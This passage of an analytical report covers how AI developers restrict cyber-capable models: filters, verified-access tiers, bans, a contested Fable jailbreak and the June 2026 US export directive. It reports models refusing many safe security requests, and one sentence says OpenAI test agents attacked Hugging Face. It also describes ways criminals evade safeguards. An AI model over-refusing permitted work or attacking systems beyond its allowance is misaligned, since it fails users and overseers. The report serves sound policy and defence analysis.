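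In response to these findings, Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes to the techniques most closely associated with high scores. The probes look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic is also developing ways to recognise patterns that ATT&CK does not cover, such as a long series of steps without human input, or a model deciding where to go next in a network. These patterns are better signs of an autonomous intrusion than the number of techniques used. But a security firm that uses Claude to test a client's network would produce the same patterns, and long unattended runs are a normal use of Claude Code.

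### Judging a single request

A tester with a client's permission scans the client's network, breaks in and collects passwords, just as a criminal would. A criminal can also claim to have permission, as the operators of both 2025 campaigns did. Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content, regardless of such claims.

Security practitioners helped develop the method. They wrote requests ranging from harmless to plainly malicious and rated them, ignoring any stated intent. When two requests received the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the group revised the ratings and tried again.

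One of the ratings measures how much an answer would contribute to an attack. Checking a company's code for syntax errors contributes nothing, looking for security weaknesses in it contributes a little, and writing a program to exploit them contributes much more. A model that must also find targets and attack them carries out nearly the whole attack. A developer can set a rule for each combination of ratings. The strictest rule in the paper allows only requests with low potential harm and at least a moderate benefit to defenders, and Linder and colleagues warn that it would block a lot of useful work.

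Ratings like these can separate requests that ATT&CK treats as identical. The researchers compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on network equipment. Administrators often need to do this on Windows, and it takes little expertise. On network equipment it is less common, harder and potentially more harmful, so a developer might reasonably allow the Windows request and refuse the other.

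Anthropic's blocks already partly disregard stated intent, since a customer cannot unlock ransomware development by giving a good reason for it. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, even from customers the company has checked. It is sensible to count stated intent only against a request, because a criminal has good reason to invent an innocent purpose, while hardly anyone would invent a malicious one.

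The proposal would be hard to apply at scale. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much experience a task required. Their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request also depended heavily on where they had worked. A developer would have to train a classifier to reproduce these judgments for a huge number of requests, and attackers would try to disguise theirs.

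A more serious problem is that attackers can split a task into parts. Listing the machines on a network, testing a password and compressing a folder are ordinary jobs for an administrator, but someone could do them in sequence to steal from a company. Linder and colleagues therefore call their method necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to combine it with checks on an account's history and on what its requests achieve together.

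They also suggest distinguishing between explaining a step and carrying it out. This would be particularly useful against autonomous intrusions, since a developer could let a model describe a weakness but stop it from exploiting one on a live system. A criminal would then have to exploit the weakness by hand and would lose most of the speed that makes an agent attractive. Authorised testers would lose that speed too, unless the developer could check who they were.

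### Late bans, returning users and missing records

In the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic has described, it banned the accounts after the attackers had taken data. The fastest remedy is to block the most clearly malicious requests as they arrive. Blocking requests to copy out data in bulk could stop an extortionist from getting the data they need to demand payment, even if every earlier step looked like routine administration. The attacker might still find another way to copy the data, but would have to do more of the work without the model.

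Monitoring over a longer period can catch tasks that a single-request check misses, but gathering evidence takes time, and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates' thefts took only hours. In the meantime, Anthropic's rules let it slow or limit an account on suspicion, which would give investigators time to look and would harm an innocent customer less than a ban.

Banned users can also come back. Anthropic reports that it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Alibaba was trying to copy Claude's abilities into its own models, not to break into networks. Few gangs could prepare accounts on that scale, but a gang would need only a few in reserve to keep working after a ban.

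Anthropic responds by tracing suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and acting against those accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This makes each replacement account more expensive, but does much less against someone using a stolen key.

Other users switch to different models. Anthropic says that researchers at Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of defeating leading models' safeguards varied by more than a hundredfold. A criminal banned by the strictest provider may therefore just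 move to a more lenient one.

Sharing intelligence is the main answer to this, because a provider that knows how a group banned elsewhere works can recognize it sooner. Anthropic is also discussing with MITRE how to add orchestration and other agent behavior to ATT&CK, so that companies can describe what they see in the same terms.

All of these measures depend on having records to examine. Some business customers use Claude under "zero data retention", which means Anthropic does not keep their requests. This protects confidential information, but it also prevents investigators who suspect misuse from reviewing weeks of past activity. Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention for Fable, as Mishcon de Reya notes, and also requires retention from customers with looser cyber limits. Some organisations are exempt in both cases. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the company's staff cannot yet review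 automated safety flags.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. That could satisfy companies with strict confidentiality rules, provided investigators can get at the records quickly when something looks wrong. Keeping records for thirty days would easily cover a 34-hour theft, but only just cover the activist's month-long campaign using stolen keys.

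## Verified access to models with strong hacking ability

A ban comes after an account has misused a model, when the data may already have been stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer verified access, which they grant based on who the customer is. OpenAI began by loosening the limits for these customers on models it already sold to the public, while Anthropic withheld an entire model from the public and gave access to a few dozen organisations. By late 2026 their rules had become similar.

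### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to stop attackers had long hindered honest security work. Teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Verified users still could not use the models to steal data, write malware or test systems without permission.

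On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced its restricted model, OpenAI said it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also announced higher tiers. Customers in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Individuals proved their identity on a web page and companies applied through their OpenAI representative, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

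OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows with two examples what each access tier allowed in May. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and the version for verified users wrote it. When the user asked to try it on a named live system, the verified version declined and GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack. The printed request contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack that system. OpenAI was relying on what it already knew about the customer, so wrongly admitting someone would affect every request they made afterwards.

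In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these on an ordinary account and 2.0 per cent with Blue, because it was still trained to refuse them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue was useful for other work, such as investigating an incident, but a criminal who got into that tier would have gained very little extra help with the most dangerous requests.

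The table gives OpenAI's current rules for its main GPT-6 models.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only if the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
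| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Both models that beat AISI's hardest network therefore keep their standard safeguards unless the customer's organisation has Red approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although in August OpenAI had described Red as open to approved individuals too. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could be misused.

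After approval, an administrator must still turn on access for particular people or projects, and users must then enable it for their requests. This protects an organisation from employees or agents accidentally running a permissive model.

OpenAI is more cautious where it cannot see what customers are doing. In April it warned that it might limit the permissive models for customers whose requests it does not keep, and for those who reach the models through another company's platform. It may not know who such a user is or what they are working on. Approval for Daybreak still does not include zero data retention, and customers with zero data retention must set up an extra safety arrangement before using GPT-6 Cyber. On Amazon's Bedrock service, OpenAI lists only GPT-5.6 models for Daybreak. It also bans customers from reselling their access or building it into a product for outsiders.

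### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The aim was for them to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners and in June added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

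When Anthropic expanded the programme, it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. About a week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it considered strong enough. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the approved group.

Fable withholds help with risky requests. According to SC Media, a probe flags suspicious requests and a classifier decides whether to block them. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. In teiss, Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, gave the example of a student who asks for help finding weaknesses in a piece of software and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable.

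The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Any paying customer can therefore already send requests to the restricted model through Fable. A criminal who found a reliable way past Fable's filters would not need a Mythos account, so the restriction is only as strong as those filters.

Anthropic has also looked for ways to share the results of Mythos without giving access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask for an attack. OpenAI similarly lets approved security firms use its models for clients, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)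 specifies that the client does not get access to the underlying model. This arrangement suits small organisations, many of which have nobody who could use such a model. But a list of a company's unpatched weaknesses would also be valuable to a thief, so the product needs to verify that the customer owns the code.

In October Anthropic opened Mythos to many more people through its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users in each organisation, adds breaking into systems with permission and developing exploits. Specialized Access, for up to 25, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

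Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier, but like every tier it includes Mythos models. In April, only selected organisations could use Mythos. Now an independent researcher with a paid plan can apply and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic now restricts what each customer may do with the model instead of restricting the model itself.

Anthropic may still refuse a genuine security organisation. It considers whether someone could divert the access or legally compel the organisation to share it, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

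### A tester, a false company and an intruder

Suppose a hospital hires a small security firm to try to break into its network. One gang sets up a company that claims to offer the same service, and another gets into the real firm's account. The firm and both gangs want a model that will carry out an intrusion, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak Red and Anthropic through Red Team Access.

| Who is asking | Main check at OpenAI | Main check at Anthropic |
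|---|---|---|
| The real firm | Review of the business and its planned work | Professional accreditation or evidence of recent testing work |
| The false company | The same review | The same evidence, preferably from sources Anthropic can check independently |
| The intruder in the firm's account | Secure logins, approved projects and monitoring | Secure logins, approved users and devices, and monitoring |

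The real firm should pass both checks, but not quickly. OpenAI asks what the firm does, what work it wants the model for and which account it will use, but does not publish how much evidence is enough. The firm may test the hospital only with explicit authorisation, and the hospital's staff are not allowed to use the model themselves. Ordinary approval covers internal use, so the firm may also need to join OpenAI's partner programme to offer the service to clients.

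Anthropic's criteria are more specific. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with relevant certificates, and a document or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but was taking longer because of demand. The firm then needs separate approval to work for clients, which takes about another week. It can have Defense Access while it waits, but that would not cover the hospital's test.

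Freelance testers have a harder time getting access, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers this work. Anthropic's earlier, simpler scheme could be much faster. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked one morning and Anthropic approved within three hours.

Defense Access would be the easiest tier for the false company to enter. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, checks the applicant's identity, and has the organisation vouch for its own security measures. A registration number proves that a company exists, but not what its staff do. This tier excludes the offensive work that the gang wants most, so the potential damage is smaller.

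The gang would need a verifiable professional history to get Red Team Access. Anthropic prefers public registries and certificate issuers as evidence, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks should stop a gang from using a recently invented company. They are weaker against criminals who really are security professionals, such as the ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned rewards for reporting flaws. Attackers can also get around identity checks. GTG-50020 did this on other online services by taking over other people's verified sessions.

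The intruder benefits from the checks the real firm has passed, so the firm's own security matters more. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses it has approved. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, devices under the customer's control and background checks on staff. In its two upper tiers, customers who use its developer console must turn off API keys, so a stolen key alone would not get an attacker in.

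If the intruder controls an employee's computer, however, requests may come from an approved device and address. The provider then has to notice a change in the work, which is difficult because a testing firm's normal requests look like attacks. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, even for verified customers, so a gang might still be blocked when it tries to make money.

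Requiring testing firms to register each client's systems before a test would help. The provider could then question a firm that registered a hospital's systems but used the model to attack a car dealer's. OpenAI mentions defined testing scopes as one possible safeguard for its partners, and Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test. But neither company's published terms require testers to submit every client's permission in advance. Such a requirement would add work and reveal confidential contracts to the AI company, though the test itself probably reveals more.

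### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of restricted access involved a handful of people in a private online forum, none of them among these applicants. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that they had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it. The report relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

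One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where the model was by combining that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor. The members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems, The Next Web reported.

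Anthropic did not confirm every detail, but the evidence Bloomberg saw makes the basic account credible. The group had been using the model for two weeks when the story appeared and reportedly still had access. Monitoring for attacks would not have helped much, since the group was apparently not carrying any out. Anthropic needed to know who was allowed to use the supplier's copy of the model and to notice when anyone else used it.

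A few curious people, starting with an insider's access, got further than GTG-50020, whose attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model all failed. Anthropic's checks on its first 50 or so partners, however careful, did not protect it from someone at a contractor. A criminal group could try to recruit or bribe such a person, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

### What strict filters cost defenders

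Verified access would matter less if ordinary models could tell safe security requests from dangerous ones. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models do this. For each of 430 tasks based on vulnerable software, it asked every model for an explanation of the flaw, a minimal demonstration that it exists, and a working exploit, which made 1,290 requests per model.

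The researchers counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Demonstrations are harder to classify, because one may only crash a program while another is nearly a finished attack. Three security experts rated each demonstration from one to four, with higher ratings for those that left an attacker less work to do, and the researchers treated the lower two ratings as safe. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only about half the time, but they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky in 82 per cent of cases.

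Five of the seven closed models refused all 703 risky requests, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the 587 safe ones. All five refused every request for a demonstration, including the 157 that the experts considered low-risk. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five, explained nearly every flaw and refused everything else. A simple rule of explaining every flaw and refusing all other requests would have scored slightly better.

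Claude Opus 5.5 was the strictest and refused nearly half of the requests for a plain explanation. That figure somewhat overstates the effect on users, because the researchers counted a switch to a weaker Claude model as a refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 got the distinction between low and high risk backwards, refusing 93 per cent of the low-risk demonstrations and 76 per cent of the high-risk ones.

Explaining the purpose of a request did not help. When the researchers added a legitimate reason to some of the requests, Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the safe ones and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky ones. The best argument for verified access is that a provider learns much more from a confirmed identity than from what a user types.

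The provider's filters or a switch to another model accounted for 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, and the tested model itself for the rest. Looser filters for verified users could therefore give defenders back a lot of help, though not necessarily all of it, since a model may still refuse without the filter, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's August comparison. Saebo and colleagues did not test verified accounts, so they cannot say how much of the problem the two schemes solve.

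The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests that the researchers could check. Strict filters therefore hinder defenders more than they hinder criminals who can run one of these models, at least for tasks that do not require the newest closed models. The test provides little evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers recorded one attempt at each request and mostly asked openly.

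Practitioners describe the same obstruction in their daily work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected the safeguards to act in fewer than five per cent of sessions, averaged over all customers, most of whom never do security work. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that legitimate security requests triggered the safeguards far more often, and that even common terms such as "impact analysis" could trigger them. Penn acknowledged that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative at launch.

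### Large firms first

A company that decides who gets the strongest model also affects which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with access can find flaws and build products that a competitor without it cannot match. Axios also says that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely.

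OpenAI's list of early participants shows why smaller firms might object. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia, among others. These companies already had some of the best-funded security teams in the world.

There is a reasonable case for starting with large companies. Large technology companies make software that almost everyone uses, so when they fix a flaw, they also protect people who have never heard of the programme. These companies are also easier to identify and more likely to have the login and device controls that the schemes require. The case is much stronger for Microsoft or Cisco than for a bank, because giving a bank access helps its customers but not its smaller competitors.

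OpenAI has responded that it wants "democratized access". In April it argued that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate. It promised instead to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to increasingly automate them so that both small and large defenders could qualify. In February it committed $10 million in credits to defenders, and small security companies such as Socket and Semgrep were among the first recipients. OpenAI's *Daybreak* now offers $1 billion in credits.

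At the time this was a fair contrast with Anthropic, which was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It is less convincing now that Anthropic lets individuals apply for a tier that includes Mythos, while OpenAI does not let them apply for Red. Credits pay for model use but do not get anyone approved. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement and probably favours companies with many customers.

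Anthropic has also given its early partners, the members of Project Glasswing, a lasting advantage. They move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, while new applicants have to prove that Red Team Access is not enough and wait for a review with no target date.

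## The US order that withdrew two Claude models, June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own rules for who may use their strongest models. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's rules by forbidding it to let foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, not crime, but the episode gives some idea of whether a government order could keep a model away from criminals.

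### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that relied on developers' cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

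Under the order, its section on testing cannot be read as authority to require a licence to release models. But the government kept its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

Another section tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to do it. This applies whichever model the offender used and however they got it. But it does little about offenders whom American police cannot reach, and ShinyHunters has survived the arrests of several members.

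### From shutdown to restoration

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, shortly after Fable 5's release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company withdrew both models within hours and left its other models running.

Some organisations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos could still use it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule, not to how much good each organisation could do with the model.

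On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* adds that these were major US firms and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. This in effect replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of trusted organisations, which is much closer to how AI companies' own access schemes work. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained withdrawn.

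The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. To act quickly, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier letters usually concerned specific buyers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented.

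The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in America, including some Anthropic staff, but not citizens or permanent residents.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A US payment card or internet address does not show a user's nationality. Business accounts are harder still to check, because one customer's software may pass on requests from thousands of people Anthropic has never dealt with. The order also took effect immediately, and the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A hurried check that let some foreign users through would have been a serious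 legal risk, so a complete shutdown was the only sure way to comply.

It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which usually means revealing something like source code. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

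The government's best reply is probably that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, so access gives away part of the technology. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the finished program a computer runs, and the rules explicitly exclude such programs from deemed exports. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology, and thinks the government's legal position is at least plausible. But the letter named the two models rather than particular kinds of answer. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators did not think existing law covered it.

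The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak of Fable, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly showed it to the government. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the result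 of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the technique consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. According to Anthropic, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing every model that has one would stop nearly all new releases.

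The fix partly supports both sides. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the dispute ended with a single new filter, tuned to the technique that Amazon's researchers had flagged. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards first. The fact that one filter was enough is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the problem was narrow. It also makes the government's original request look more reasonable, since Anthropic could meet it in under three weeks. Tom's Hardware describes the blocked prompt as one that could find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, which is more serious than fixing flaws.

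Officials had other reasons to worry about these models. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June, citing the head of the NSA, that a tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. A US official later confirmed to the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). This is good evidence of what Mythos could do for approved testers, but much weaker evidence of what a stranger could do with Fable, because Anthropic had added filters to Fable to restrict such use.

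On 14 June, more than 100 security experts and executives from companies including Adobe and Nvidia asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. They also wanted the government to commit to assessing such risks openly and scientifically, SecurityWeek reported.

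The comparison is fairly accurate for GPT-5.5, which had solved about three quarters as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview. It is weaker for open-weight models, which were several months behind in hacking. If other models are nearly as good, both attackers and defenders lose little when the government withdraws Mythos. The experts made a stronger argument when they warned, according to the Associated Press, that it was dangerous to withdraw the best defensive tools without good reason while adversaries were improving quickly.

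### What it would stop a criminal group from doing

A nationality rule would affect criminals quite differently from a complete shutdown. The middle column of the table applies only if Anthropic could have checked its customers' nationality and kept the models running for Americans.

| How the group gets a model | Nationality rule | Complete shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen's own account | No effect | Loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
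| A foreign member's own account | Loses both, unless a false identity passes the check | Loses both |
| A key stolen from an American company | Probably no effect | Loses both |
| GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model | No effect | No effect |
| A downloaded model | No effect | No effect |

Many of the criminals in Anthropic's reports appear to be foreign, such as the Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold fake access to Claude. A nationality check would make it harder for them to open accounts, but they already know how to steal existing ones, and a group with one American member could have that person open one. Citizenship is also a poor sign of criminal intent. The rule would have excluded legitimate foreign users, such as a hospital's security team in Toronto, while still admitting American extortionists.

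The shutdown was far more effective while it lasted, because nobody could send requests to the two models under any name. It would also have cut off a group mid-intrusion, which finding and banning accounts is often too slow to do. A government that learned criminals already had a universal jailbreak might have good reason to order a shutdown.

The June 2026 shutdown, however, removed models that criminals are not known to have used, while the weaker Claude models they were using stayed available. Some criminals may have been about to misuse Fable, but having to wait until 1 July would have delayed them by less than three weeks.

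Even a permanent ban would have left criminals with open-weight models. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which do not need an American licence to publish them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help reduce the risks from these models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

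The new filter probably did more against crime than the nationality rule could have, because it applies to every request that reaches Fable, regardless of who is using the account or their nationality. But it targets only one technique, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

### The cost to defenders

Security teams that had begun using the two models lost access without warning, and Axios reports that the loss hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. The executive order had directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, another part of the government made the two Claude models unavailable, although they were among the most obvious candidates for that purpose.

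The directive may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models whose safeguards they needed to fix. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that needed the repair.

When Fable 5 returned after the controls ended, it passed some routine work, including coding and debugging, to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). Much of a defender's work is reading and repairing code, so a filter for software attacks is likely to catch some of that work too.

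It is hard to judge how much harm this did. Cisco and Dragos still had Mythos Preview, and others could use GPT-5.5. But a team that had built its tools around Fable had to change them at short notice, and then had to consider that the government might withdraw the next model too.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened before the release of OpenAI's next model rather than after it. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* states that officials requested this limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials wanted time to identify threats before "malicious actors and rogue foreign governments" could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release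 after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

Releasing the model first to a few partners known to OpenAI was a better way to keep a new model from criminals, who could have gained access only through one of those partners. The restriction did not depend on nationality, and no customer had yet come to rely on the model. But the delay was short, since the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, and it would help potential victims only if someone used the time to find and fix weaknesses.

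Limiting which customers can use a model also cannot control what the model does inside its developer's laboratory. On the evening of 8 July, OpenAI's test agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol, set up the message board from which they later attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to making government review of access "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

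### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. No single step created a licence, he writes in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary in name only. He described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026).

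*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. It added that the executive order had looked like involuntary licensing from the day Trump signed it.

The argument depends on whether OpenAI could have refused. The executive order gave officials no power to compel it, and the company might have agreed anyway to keep good relations with a major customer and regulator. Still, any developer that had just watched Anthropic lose two products on a Friday evening would take a request from the same administration seriously. The description seems fair for these two companies in the summer of 2026.

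The comparison to licensing is too generous in one respect, because an ordinary licensing system has published standards, and an applicant who fails can find out why and appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. In October, Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so at least some sharing has continued.

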